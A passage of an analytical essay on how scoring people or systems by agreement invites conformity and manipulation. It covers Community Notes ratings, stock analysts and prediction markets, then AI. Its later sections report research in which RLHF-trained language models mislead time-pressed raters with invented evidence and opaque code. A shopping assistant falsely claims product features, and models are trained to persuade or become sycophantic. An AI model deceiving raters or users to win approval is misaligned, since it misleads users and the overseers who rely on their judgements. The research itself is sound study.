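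Even if Rating Impact changed how people rated, the change may have been for the better. Pilgrim and Becker's formula for combining one's own estimate with the group's gives a weighted average, like *a*\*. A rater who is learning from others and a rater who is hiding an opinion can therefore submit the same number. Only the learner's private opinion has changed, and the data do not record private opinions. A contributor might also notice that notes with good sources persuade both sides and start rating them higher. X would probably consider this learning to rate well, since the programme is meant to find notes that people with different views consider helpful.

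The rules also give raters less reason to conform on controversial notes than they have in the model. A note that divides raters usually remains at "Needs More Ratings", where ratings earn neither credit nor a penalty. Someone who wants a higher score therefore has more reason to avoid such notes than to rate them dishonestly. That fits the finding that minority raters moved to other subjects.

Without ground truth for these ratings, nobody can say whether the verdicts became more or less accurate. Outside checks of particular notes suggest that a Helpful verdict is some evidence of accuracy. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. The absence of a verdict is much weaker evidence about a note's quality. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study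 in which 74% of misleading posts that had accurate notes never displayed them.

There is good evidence that rating patterns changed in late 2022, but much weaker evidence that Rating Impact caused the change. The study also cannot show that the change made verdicts worse. The causal evidence would be stronger if, for example, X had introduced the score for a randomly chosen half of its contributors first.

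### Whether predictable raters are reliable

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose to stop rewarding agreement with the verdict and to give more weight to raters whose behaviour is stable.

1. Fit the ordinary model to all the ratings.
2. Subtract each predicted rating from the actual one. The difference is the residual.
3. Average each rater's squared residuals to estimate that person's variance.
4. Fit the model again, weighting each person's ratings by 1 divided by their variance.

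A rater who always favours one side keeps a high weight, because *f*ᵤ already accounts for that preference. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that, if everyone reports honestly, no other set of fixed rater weights gives more precise estimates of helpfulness in large samples. They leave open whether the method would encourage honesty.

They tested the method on ratings up to June 2024, using each week's estimates to predict the following week's ratings. The average absolute residual was 5.73% lower than with the ordinary model, and the median was 27.99% lower. The method therefore predicts ratings somewhat better, but those ratings come from the same crowd, so this does not show that it is better at identifying accurate notes.

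Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) warn in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that any method that equates consistency with quality will rate predictable partisans as reliable. They list weighting by inverse variance, the principle behind the stability method, among the natural fixes that fail. If predictability brought influence, raters could easily gain influence by always voting with their own side.

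The method also rewards agreement more than its description suggests. The residual is

*r* − μ − *h*ᵤ − *i*ₙ − *f*ᵤ · *g*ₙ,

and *i*ₙ is the crowd's own estimate of the note's helpfulness. Raters can disagree with the crowd at no cost if they are consistently harsh, or if they disagree along the one axis that the model recognises. Any other disagreement makes their residuals larger.

A pharmacologist might rate most notes much as the model predicts, with an average squared residual of 0.04. But one in five of the notes she rates is about drugs. Both political sides like these notes, and the model predicts that she will rate them 0.8, but she knows they are wrong and rates them 0. Her variance becomes 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, so her correct ratings on drugs cut her weight to a quarter of what it would have been without them.

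Goyal and colleagues instead estimate how strongly each person's ratings rise and fall with a note's estimated quality, after removing the effect of viewpoint. Someone who rates notes purely by party then has little influence on the estimate of quality. They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. For notes that drew many ratings, the method matched the ordinary model's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. Since there is no ground truth, accuracy here can only mean closeness to an estimate based on more ratings.

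This deals with the partisan but not the pharmacologist, because the quality estimates still come from everybody's ratings. Goyal and colleagues compare their approach to peer prediction, which has a similar weakness. It can show which raters follow the crowd's sense of quality, but not whether the crowd is right.

### When raters move the verdict

So far the concern has been conformity. Raters can also have influence, by changing the verdict itself or the ratings that others give.

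Public display is one way early ratings can influence later ones. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 437,396 notes and about 35 million ratings. X had displayed 43,782 of the notes, and 30.2% of those later lost their Helpful status and disappeared. The researchers counted ratings in 15-minute intervals, from four hours before a note appeared to four hours after.

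Once a note appeared, the number of ratings rose by 39%. The number of Helpful ratings minus Not Helpful ratings also rose, by about a quarter of a rating per interval. People who had usually agreed with the note's author became more favourable, while those who had usually disagreed became less so. This second group gave only 7.9% of the ratings in the eight-hour window, but their ratings mattered because the algorithm's score depends on agreement between different viewpoints. Leaving out the ratings this group gave after display raised the estimated helpfulness of notes that had disappeared more than that of notes that stayed up.

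The result resembles the experiment in which one random up-vote raised a comment's final score, but it is weaker evidence of influence because X does not choose at random which notes to display. X displays a note just after its ratings pass the threshold, and the people who then see it might have rated it the same way if they had seen it earlier. Chuai and colleagues suspect ideological or strategic voting because the reaction was so polarised, but they say their data cannot distinguish between personal bias, ordinary disagreement and coordination.

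Some coordination certainly happens. The Tow Center, writing in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner had made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim became Helpful after about three hours. The owner asked subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day it went back to "Needs More Ratings". The Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals across this channel and a second one. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, since three in ten displayed notes disappear anyway.

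Under the scoring rules described above, these subscribers would earn no points for their votes, because they rated the note after it had a status. But the people they outvoted, who had correctly rated it Helpful at the start, would lose their credit if it stayed at "Needs More Ratings".

To see what larger groups could do, Truong and colleagues simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters and ran X's open-source algorithm on the results. They decided which notes were helpful, so the simulation had a ground truth. They made some raters "bad", meaning that these raters marked down notes they recognised as helpful.

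When few raters were bad, the filter worked fairly well, because bad raters kept disagreeing with the verdict and the algorithm removed them. When about 12% of raters were bad and always behaved badly, every published note was unhelpful. There were enough bad raters to change the verdicts, so their ratings matched the verdicts and the filter kept them. By the same logic, honest raters would then appear unreliable.

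Groups that targeted only one side's notes had to be larger, about 20% of raters, but they could suppress nearly all of those notes while leaving the other side's untouched. When raters were more polarised, or mostly chose notes from one side, groups as small as 5% of raters could sometimes suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

These thresholds are only rough guides to the real system. The simulated bad raters could always tell which notes were helpful, which real bad raters could not do. Twelve percent of today's raters is about 180,000 people, far more than most campaigns could organise. But a campaign against a single note needs far fewer, since the median published note has only 57 ratings.

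Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, show that coordinated accounts could make the core model falsely detect agreement across viewpoints, and they report that X has deployed countermeasures. Other safeguards X has added to the core model include detecting groups of accounts that rate together, predicting which notes are likely to change status, and waiting for more ratings before displaying a provisionally helpful note.

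## Trend-spotters, stock analysts and prediction markets

Raters on Community Notes help decide the verdicts that X then uses to score them. In other settings that reward being early, people's influence on the result varies widely. An early fan of an obscure film has almost none. A well-known stock analyst can change other analysts' forecasts, and a bettor can sometimes change the event or the report that decides who gets paid.

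### People who keep finding hits early

Medo, Mariani and colleagues (2016), in *Identification and impact of discoverers in online social systems*, looked for users who are repeatedly among the first to pick items that later become very popular. They call these users discoverers. Their method takes the most popular 1% of items in a dataset and credits the first five users who picked each one with a discovery. If there are *D* discoveries among *L* picks, a random pick is a discovery with probability *p* = *D*/*L*. The chance that a user with *k* picks makes at least *d* discoveries by luck is then

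*P* = Σ C(*k*, *n*) *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ⁿ, summing over *n* from *d* to *k*,

where C(*k*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* picks out of *k*. The user's "surprisal" is −ln *P*, which is higher for less likely records.

Among hundreds of thousands of users, a few will have very good records by luck. Medo and colleagues therefore simulated each dataset 10,000 times with discoveries assigned at random, and averaged the highest surprisal from each run. They count users as discoverers only if their surprisal is above that average.

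| Dataset | Users | Discoverers | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (DVDs rated 4 or 5 stars) | 406,275 | 49 | 0.01% |
| Delicious (web bookmarks) | 107,810 | 525 | 0.49% |
| Yelp (businesses rated 4 or 5 stars) | 80,840 | 30 | 0.04% |

One Amazon user made 59 discoveries in 283 picks, where luck would have produced about 1.4. The researchers also found records too good to be luck in film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens, reviews on Epinions, and the search keywords that sellers on Taobao attached to their products.

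These records also predicted the later popularity of new items. Medo and colleagues calculated each user's surprisal from one period, took new items that only one person had picked so far, and tracked their popularity in the next period. On Amazon, the items picked by high-surprisal users became 10 times as popular as those picked by users with no discoveries. On Delicious, the ratio was 6.1.

The test somewhat favors people who are merely quick, because it treats every pick as equally likely to be a discovery, although a pick can only be one if fewer than five people chose the item earlier. *Identification and modeling of discoverers in online social systems* (Medo, Mariani and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, describes a program that picks every new item before anyone else. By definition, 1% of its picks would be discoveries. That is below the average rate on Delicious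 but about twice the average on Amazon, so a program that ignores quality could pass as a discoverer on Amazon if it made enough picks. Its rate would still be well below the 21% of the user above.

### Whether discoverers create the hits

Discoverers might succeed because they have good taste or because their choices make things popular. Medo and colleagues reject influence as the main explanation, partly because most of these sites gave users no direct way to affect one another. Yelp has friendships, but its discoverers averaged only 7 friends, compared with 10.3 for all users in the dataset, and no two discoverers were friends. Amazon customers did not find discoverers' reviews especially useful. Amazon also gives some reviewers a head start by sending them products before release, but fewer than 30% of the Amazon discoverers belonged to that programme.

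This is good evidence that discoverers are not local celebrities, but weaker evidence that their picks had no effect, because a pick can influence strangers through a popularity list or a recommendation. MovieLens exists to recommend films, and Delicious helped people discover bookmarks. Delicious users could also form friendships, but the researchers had no data on them. On Yelp, people read reviews by strangers, so counting friends misses much of the possible influence.

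The researchers' own model of how hits arise includes influence of this kind. Some simulated users choose items by their inherent appeal. The rest follow popularity, and choose among items of the same age with probability proportional to

*k* + 1,

where *k* is the number of people who have already picked the item. The first pick therefore doubles a new item's chance of attracting the next popularity-driven user, and five picks multiply it by six. As the 2015 version says, these users are likely to copy the finds of users with better taste.

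In the model, everybody's pick counts the same, so a popularity list amplifies whatever anyone picks early and doesn't explain why the same few people keep picking winners. In simulations where 400 of 4,000 users responded to appeal, 95% of the 50 users with the highest surprisal came from that group. I would trust this result less on a site where some users have large followings. The method would probably label someone with poor taste and a big audience a discoverer, and the simulation contains no such users.

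### Shoppers and listeners with a nose for success

Rossetti, Milli and colleagues, in *Forecasting success via early adoptions analysis*, studied a similar group, whom they call "Hit-Savvy". They used two years of listening by 70,837 British users of the music site Last.fm and a year of purchases by 620,026 customers of Coop, an Italian supermarket chain. Each person's score is

(*h* − *k* − *f*) / (*h* + *k* + *f*),

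where *h* is the number of hits the person adopted before adoption peaked, *k* the number adopted later, and *f* the number of flops. Someone with six early hits, one late hit and three flops scores 0.2. Anyone above zero is Hit-Savvy.

The number of people who qualify as Hit-Savvy depends heavily on how a hit is defined. When hits are the 10% of new items with the most adopters, 9 Last.fm users (0.01%) and 28 Coop customers (0.004%) qualify. When hits are items that attract new adopters at a growing rate, 1,034 Last.fm users (1.5%) and 54,670 Coop customers (8.8%) qualify. A person who tried only one new product can get a perfect score, and the definition has no test for luck like the one Medo and colleagues used.

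Rossetti and colleagues tested whether these people help to predict success. Under the growth definition, 77% of the Last.fm artists that their method identified as future hits became hits, compared with 64% after they shuffled who had adopted what. For Coop, the figures were 78% and 55%. The signal is real but fades, since only 30% of the Last.fm listeners first selected as most useful still helped to predict success nine months later.

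The paper assumes that Hit-Savvy people simply follow their own taste, while granting that taste-makers and taste-spotters are hard to tell apart in practice. The assumption is fairly safe in a supermarket, where few shoppers study each other's baskets, but less so on Last.fm, where people go to share their taste. Publicity alone did not guarantee success there, since most of the unexpected flops were artists with huge media exposure, such as contestants on music reality shows, who then lost the public's interest. But a hit in this analysis had to keep growing, and a score based on total listeners might have rewarded people who listened to the contestants early.

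### Analysts whom others follow

Stock analysts publish forecasts of company earnings under their own names and read each other's work, so they have more influence than an anonymous DVD buyer. Cooper, Day and Lewis (2001), in *Following the leader*, ranked analysts by the timing of their forecasts. Their leader-follower ratio compares how long other analysts' forecasts came before an analyst's own with how soon others came after it:

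LFR = total days since the preceding forecasts / total days until the following ones.

Suppose an analyst publishes a forecast when the last three forecasts by others are 6, 9 and 12 days old. Three more analysts then publish 1, 3 and 5 days after her. Her ratio is (6 + 9 + 12)/(1 + 3 + 5) = 3. A ratio above 1 suggests that she leads, because she published after a quiet period and others responded quickly.

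One forecast is not enough to establish this. If other analysts published at random and at the same average rate before and after her, a ratio of 3 or more would occur about one time in ten. If her ratio stayed that high over ten forecasts, luck would be a very poor explanation.

Shared news is a more serious problem. If a company announces a new product and one analyst responds within hours while the rest take three days, the quick one looks like a leader even if nobody read her forecast. Researchers therefore discard forecasts made close to scheduled earnings announcements. *Speed and Expertise in Stock Picking* (Boulland, Ornthanalai and Womack) applies the ratio to changes in buy and sell recommendations, and leaves out any change within 15 days of an earnings announcement. This doesn't remove the effect of unscheduled news. The ratio also doesn't take the content of forecasts into account,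 so an analyst whom everyone rushes to contradict scores as well as one whom everyone copies.

Cooper and colleagues found that leaders' forecasts moved stock prices more than followers' did, and that rankings by timeliness were more informative than rankings by accuracy or by the trading volume that forecasts generated. This makes sense because a follower can be accurate by copying a leader and adding the latest news, so an accuracy score can give followers credit for other people's work. Investors learn little from a forecast that mostly repeats one they have seen.

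A price change shows that investors took the forecast seriously, but not that it was right. *Leaders and Followers among Security Analysts* (Wang, 2006), a master's project on American technology companies, compared the accuracy of leaders, the analysts who went first, with that of followers. It used a scale from 0 for the least accurate analyst of a stock to 1 for the most accurate. Six months before the end of the financial year, leaders averaged 0.486 and followers 0.512, a small but statistically significant difference. Leaders may have been less accurate because they had less information to work with. Three months before the end of the year, there was no significant difference. Leaders also strayed further from the average forecast.

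Few of them led for long, either. About 32% of Wang's analysts led on at least one company in a given year, 11% did so two years running and 4.6% three years running. If leadership were reassigned at random every year, the last two figures would be about 10% and 3%.

### Separating influence from shared news

Cohn and Juergens (2014) measured influence more directly in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, using 247,032 sets of three forecasts of American companies' annual earnings. In each set, one analyst forecasts a company's earnings, a second analyst does the same, and the first then revises. If the first forecasts $1.00 per share, the second forecasts $1.10 and the first moves to $1.03, the first has closed 30% of the gap.

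Some of that movement reflects news that reached both analysts. Less news can arrive between the first two forecasts when they are closer together in time, so Cohn and Juergens estimated how much of the gap analysts would close if no time passed between them. They estimated between 21% and 36%, which was most of the average movement. Each extra day between the forecasts added about half a percentage point, which they attribute to shared news.

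The estimate assumes that news does not cluster in the short intervals between forecasts. The method is supported by one check, which found that estimated influence was highest between 1992 and 2000, when analysts could see one another's forecasts almost immediately and a new American rule had not yet limited what companies could tell favoured analysts privately. This much influence does not look excessive, because two equally good analysts with no other information would do best to adopt the average of their two forecasts.

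The profession seems to reward influence as well as accuracy. Among analysts with similar average accuracy, the more influential ones were more likely to become "All-Stars" in *Institutional Investor* magazine's rankings, more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage and less likely to leave the profession. Influence might reflect something else that clients value, such as being early with real information. Reputation also brings influence, so causation may run both ways. But All-Star status would still be an imperfect measure of accuracy, because it partly reflects an analyst's influence on other analysts.

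### When rivals' mistakes raise a forecaster's score

Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast company earnings, used to let its users see each other's estimates. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* tracked what users looked at before forecasting. Those who saw more public information gave less weight to their private information. Their own forecasts improved, but the consensus became less accurate because it included less private information. Users who chose to look may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also ran experiments with Estimize that restricted what users could see for randomly selected stocks. The consensus was again more accurate when forecasts were independent, and Estimize switched to a blind format.

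Blind forecasting also removes one way to exploit relative scores, which compare a forecaster with rivals on the same question. Relative scores don't penalize people for choosing hard questions, but a forecaster can raise her score either by being more accurate or by making her rivals less accurate.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and reports 80%. Her score is the rivals' Brier score minus her own. If the rivals report *r*, she expects a score of (*r* − 0.8)².

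| What she tells her rivals | Their forecast | Her expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| Her real evidence | 80% | 0 |
| Nothing | 50% | 0.09 |
| A misleading argument | 30% | 0.25 |

Her own forecast is equally accurate in all three cases, but she gains most by misleading the others and least by helping them. This score rewards her for pushing other people away from what she actually believes, whereas an agreement score would reward her for drawing them towards her stated view. A forecaster who cares about her reputation or the answer may well share her evidence despite this incentive. Hiding forecasts helps less if people can still mislead each other in the comments.

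### Changing what settles the bet

Prediction markets settle on an outside event, which avoids the problem of a self-resolving market, where traders' own prices decide the payout. This protects them only if traders cannot affect the event or the record of it.

Sometimes one person can decide the outcome of a bet in a few seconds. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out a list of words, including "Bitcoin" and "staking", because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. He announced what he was doing, so he clearly changed the outcome on purpose. There is no public evidence that he profited.

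Bettors may try to change how an event is reported when they can't change the event itself. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent at The Times of Israel, wrote that bettors had pressed him to alter a report of an Iranian missile strike and eventually threatened his life over it. Money on the betting site Polymarket depended on whether the missile had hit the ground or been intercepted. By his account, the bettors failed to get the report changed.

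The evidence is less complete in a case from November 2025. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, publishes a map of the fighting in Ukraine that Polymarket used to settle a bet on the town of Myrnohrad. Shortly before the bet settled, somebody edited the map to show a Russian advance. The institute removed the edit and acknowledged that it was unauthorised. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that whoever made the edit had money on the result.

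Very short contracts can create a similar incentive without involving a journalist or a mapmaker. Suppose a trader holds 200,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the price of Bitcoin rises over five minutes. With seconds left, the price is slightly too low and the trader has a 40% chance of winning. If buying Bitcoin would raise that chance to 90% but lose $30,000 on the purchases, the trader would expect to gain $70,000 overall. These numbers are invented and illustrate only a motive. Evidence of manipulation would include bursts of buying in the last seconds that reverse after settlement, especially when large bets depend on a tiny price change.

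Disputed Polymarket bets can go to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. Voters who side with the majority earn rewards, and those who don't can lose part of their stake, so the vote works as an agreement score. In March 2025, a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April settled as "yes", although the two countries had not signed one. According to press reports, a single holder had cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification of the rules but gave no refunds.

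Many users called this an attack. The large holder may have bet on "yes", but the vote alone can't show that. A voter with no bet who expected the others to choose "yes" would also have had a reason to choose it, regardless of what Ukraine had signed.

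## AI systems that score by agreement or are trained on it

Polymarket's token holders vote on a handful of disputed bets, but an AI system could check thousands of old claims by a single commentator. At present, pundits who make bold, wrong predictions can simply make new ones. *Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes "reliability tracking", a browser widget that rates public figures on their past statements and displays warnings about the unreliable ones.

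### Reliability tracking, step by step

1. The tool collects a person's past public statements.
2. It samples specific claims, dates them and sorts them into types, such as facts, predictions and promises.
3. A language model scores each claim. It compares factual claims with primary sources and predictions with what happened afterwards, and checks whether the person kept their promises on time.
4. The tool combines the scores into a rating for each type of claim, and users can inspect and adjust the method.

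Forethought estimates that rating one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. For vague claims, the tool would average over the plausible readings. People might protect their ratings by saying only dull things or by deleting old mistakes, so the tool would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones.

Most of this scoring doesn't depend on agreement. If the columnist predicted that a company would apply for approval of a new drug by December, the company either applied or didn't, whatever her readers think. The exception is controversial topics, where Forethought's best guess is to let users name sources they trust, to mark the topic as controversial, or both. If users name sources, the system would judge claims by whether they agree with those sources.

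In a made-up example, the tracker scores 100 claims by the columnist and 100 by a little-known pharmacist. Events and primary sources settle 60 of each person's claims, and the columnist is right on 33 and the pharmacist on 42. The user's trusted sources settle the other 40. Several of these sources read the columnist, and they side with her on 36 claims and with the pharmacist on 20. The columnist therefore scores 69 and the pharmacist 62, although the pharmacist was right more often on the claims that could be checked. A user who saw the disputed claims separately would notice this, so it is very important to mark them.

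If the tool compares a claim from 2020 with what the trusted sources think in 2026, the columnist gets credit for any of them she persuaded in between. Comparing it with what they thought in 2020 would avoid this, but would penalize her for being early. Influence may also affect scores through the language model that does the scoring, because it was trained on text in which popular claims appear many times. Forethought separately proposes a tool that traces claims back to their original evidence and looks for circular citations, which would help where copying can be detected.

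### Trust in the tools themselves

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a 2026 follow-up, describes how tools like this could go wrong as AI takes over more of the work of building them. Developers can test a forecasting tool against events, but a tool that clarifies concepts is much harder to test, and training it on what people find helpful could easily make it more persuasive instead of more accurate.

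The other worry is that trust can sustain itself, because people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others have adopted. A mediocre tool that arrived early could recommend itself, criticise its rivals and become hard to displace. Forethought wants outsiders to be able to audit these tools, and suggests that organisations without a commercial stake could publish evaluations of them. Most of these tools don't exist yet, so there is little evidence for or against the worry. But a user who let such a tool choose the trusted sources for its own ratings would have no independent check on it.

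Forethought also proposes extending AI-written Community Notes from X to the rest of the web, which would cost roughly one to ten cents per tweet-length text. To publish notes faster, AI classifiers would predict whether a large consensus of readers will find a note helpful, and these predictions would be checked against readers' actual reactions.

Forethought calls those reader reactions "ground truth", but they show only what readers agree on, and readers can agree that a false note is helpful. Readers would also react only after the classifier had shown them the note. Ratings on X shifted once notes were displayed, so some of the classifier's predictions might come true partly because it made them. Developers also select for approval when they try many versions of a note-writing bot and keep the one that raters like best. Whether this also selects for accuracy depends on how well the raters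 can check the notes.

### Answers that people approve of

Many developers train language models directly on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and training then makes highly rated answers more common.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effects of training on human feedback when raters have little time. They trained two small 7-billion-parameter models. One was based on Llama 2 and answered questions about long stories, and the other was based on DeepSeek-Coder and wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the story, had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

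| Task | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct. After training, the story model defended its wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. The programming model was rewarded for passing each problem's two easiest tests. After training, its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

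The experiment behind this well-known result had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut each story to a small fragment. In about 87% of cases, the fragment did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument only for how good it sounded.

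Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories off again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the other two models, although they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

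Wen's team replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check. The critics are right that this is a poor test of ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give both models the information they need. It better resembles the question about thirty years of weight-loss drugs, where neither the source nor the panel can look up the answer, so the panel can only reward answers for sounding right.

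### Successors to the first experiment

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an AI shopping assistant whose customers could see only the prices of three products. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information about the feature. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, and used another AI model to classify its claims.

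| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions. They found that training had mainly made what it told customers depend less on those beliefs, and did not seem to have confused it about the facts. The reward was based on customers' immediate satisfaction, before they could discover that the product lacked the feature. A reward given after the customer had used the product would be closer to a check against ground truth.

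In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o mini to simulate a panel of 20 people. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and were trained on whichever version most of the panel preferred. Harmful content, such as disinformation, became more common in nine of ten comparisons. Some of the large percentage increases started from low rates. For example, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%.

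The link between approval and dishonesty was also uneven. With the simpler of two training methods, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but the panel liked its pitches hardly any better. Llama's pitches gained much more approval, while the misleading share rose only from 2.3% to 2.4%, and its social media posts became more popular and more accurate. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. So training on approval often reduces accuracy somewhat, but not always.

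Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. They study sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In an idealised form of RLHF, the probability of each answer *y* after training is proportional to

π₀(*y*) · exp(β*r*(*y*)),

where π₀(*y*) is its probability before training, *r*(*y*) is its reward and β is the strength of the training. An undesirable kind of answer becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(β*r*) is higher for that kind than for the rest.

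Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and raters' preferences give agreement a reward of 1 and correction a reward of 0.5. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model agrees 54% of the time. With β = 4, it agrees 76% of the time. A model nearly certain of the facts, which agreed only 1% of the time before training, would agree less than 3% of the time after training with β = 2. The harm is therefore greatest on questions where the model starts out unsure.

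In their experiments, such gaps in reward were common and predicted which way behaviour would drift. Their remedy is to subtract just enough reward from agreement to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level, but this requires knowing which user beliefs are false.

### When a model votes on its own answers

A model's own answers can also serve as the reference panel. The developer samples many answers to the same question and rewards those that match the most common one, which requires no human raters or answer key.

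The same formula shows what this can gain and lose on two hypothetical maths questions. On the first, the model gives the right answer half the time, more often than any single wrong answer. On the second, it gives one wrong answer half the time and the right answer 30% of the time. The example assumes that the developer draws enough samples to identify the most common answer, and that training multiplies that answer's odds by 20.

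| | Right answers before | Right answers after | Agreement with the vote after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Majority wrong | 30% | 3% | 95% |
| Average | 40% | 49% | 95% |

The average improves, as it would in any mix where the vote is right on more than about three-eighths of the questions. A single answer becomes nearly as good as a vote over many, which saves compute. But on the second question, training has almost eliminated the right answer, and agreement is as high as on the first. The samples resemble Barnett's strut-watchers, so drawing more of them makes the vote more stable but no more likely to be right.

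### Training a model to change minds

The experiments so far rewarded models for answers that people liked. Researchers can also reward a model for changing people's opinions, which is the purest case of scoring by influence.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. As part of this work, the researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

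For small and large open models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Other ways of making models more persuasive reduced accuracy more. The most persuasive strategy was telling the model to use facts and evidence, which made conversations 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

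The evidence suggests that false claims don't persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The models seem to have persuaded people by saying a lot, and to have made more mistakes when they said more. A score based on changed minds therefore rewards volume rather than falsehood itself, and gives the persuader no reason to check whether its claims are true.

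In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Eight hours of coaching with the AI did not help the debaters significantly. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, which cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

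Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is a problem for agreement scores because it suggests that these listeners were close to Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, at least during a conversation of about 14 minutes.

### How much persuasion lasts

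When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. An agreement score taken on the day would therefore give a persuasive AI much more credit than one taken the following year. Waiting helps less with a columnist whose readers come back every week, because each column can renew the effect.

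The result also depends on what counts as agreement. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a model's effect on people's attitudes did not predict its effect on their actions. Prompts that told the AI to supply information about an issue had larger effects on attitudes but not on behaviour.

All these participants had agreed to a conversation with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 Americans used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that slipped in arguments against their own view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

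The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 that one openly persuasive conversation achieved. The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. Only 60% of the people in the hidden campaign ever saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt mentions. If the campaign had no effect on the other 40%, the average effect on those who saw a mention was still only about 0.06.

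This is reassuring about hidden persuasion on a topic that people rarely discuss. It is less reassuring about an assistant that people consult on the disputed question itself, because someone who asks whether a weight-loss drug is safe has already started the conversation.

### Debates in which persuasion can help

Persuasive skill may be less dangerous when an equally skilled opponent argues the other side. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), two models read a story and defend opposite answers to a question about it, and the judge sees only their arguments. The researchers swap the sides so that neither model benefits from having the easier answer. They measure persuasiveness by how often a model wins, and accuracy by how often the judge picks the right answer when two copies of the same model debate.

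To see why training for persuasion could then improve accuracy, suppose the judge's log-odds of choosing an answer equal the strength of the case for it minus the strength of the case against it.

| | Case for the true answer | Case for the false answer | Judge picks the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
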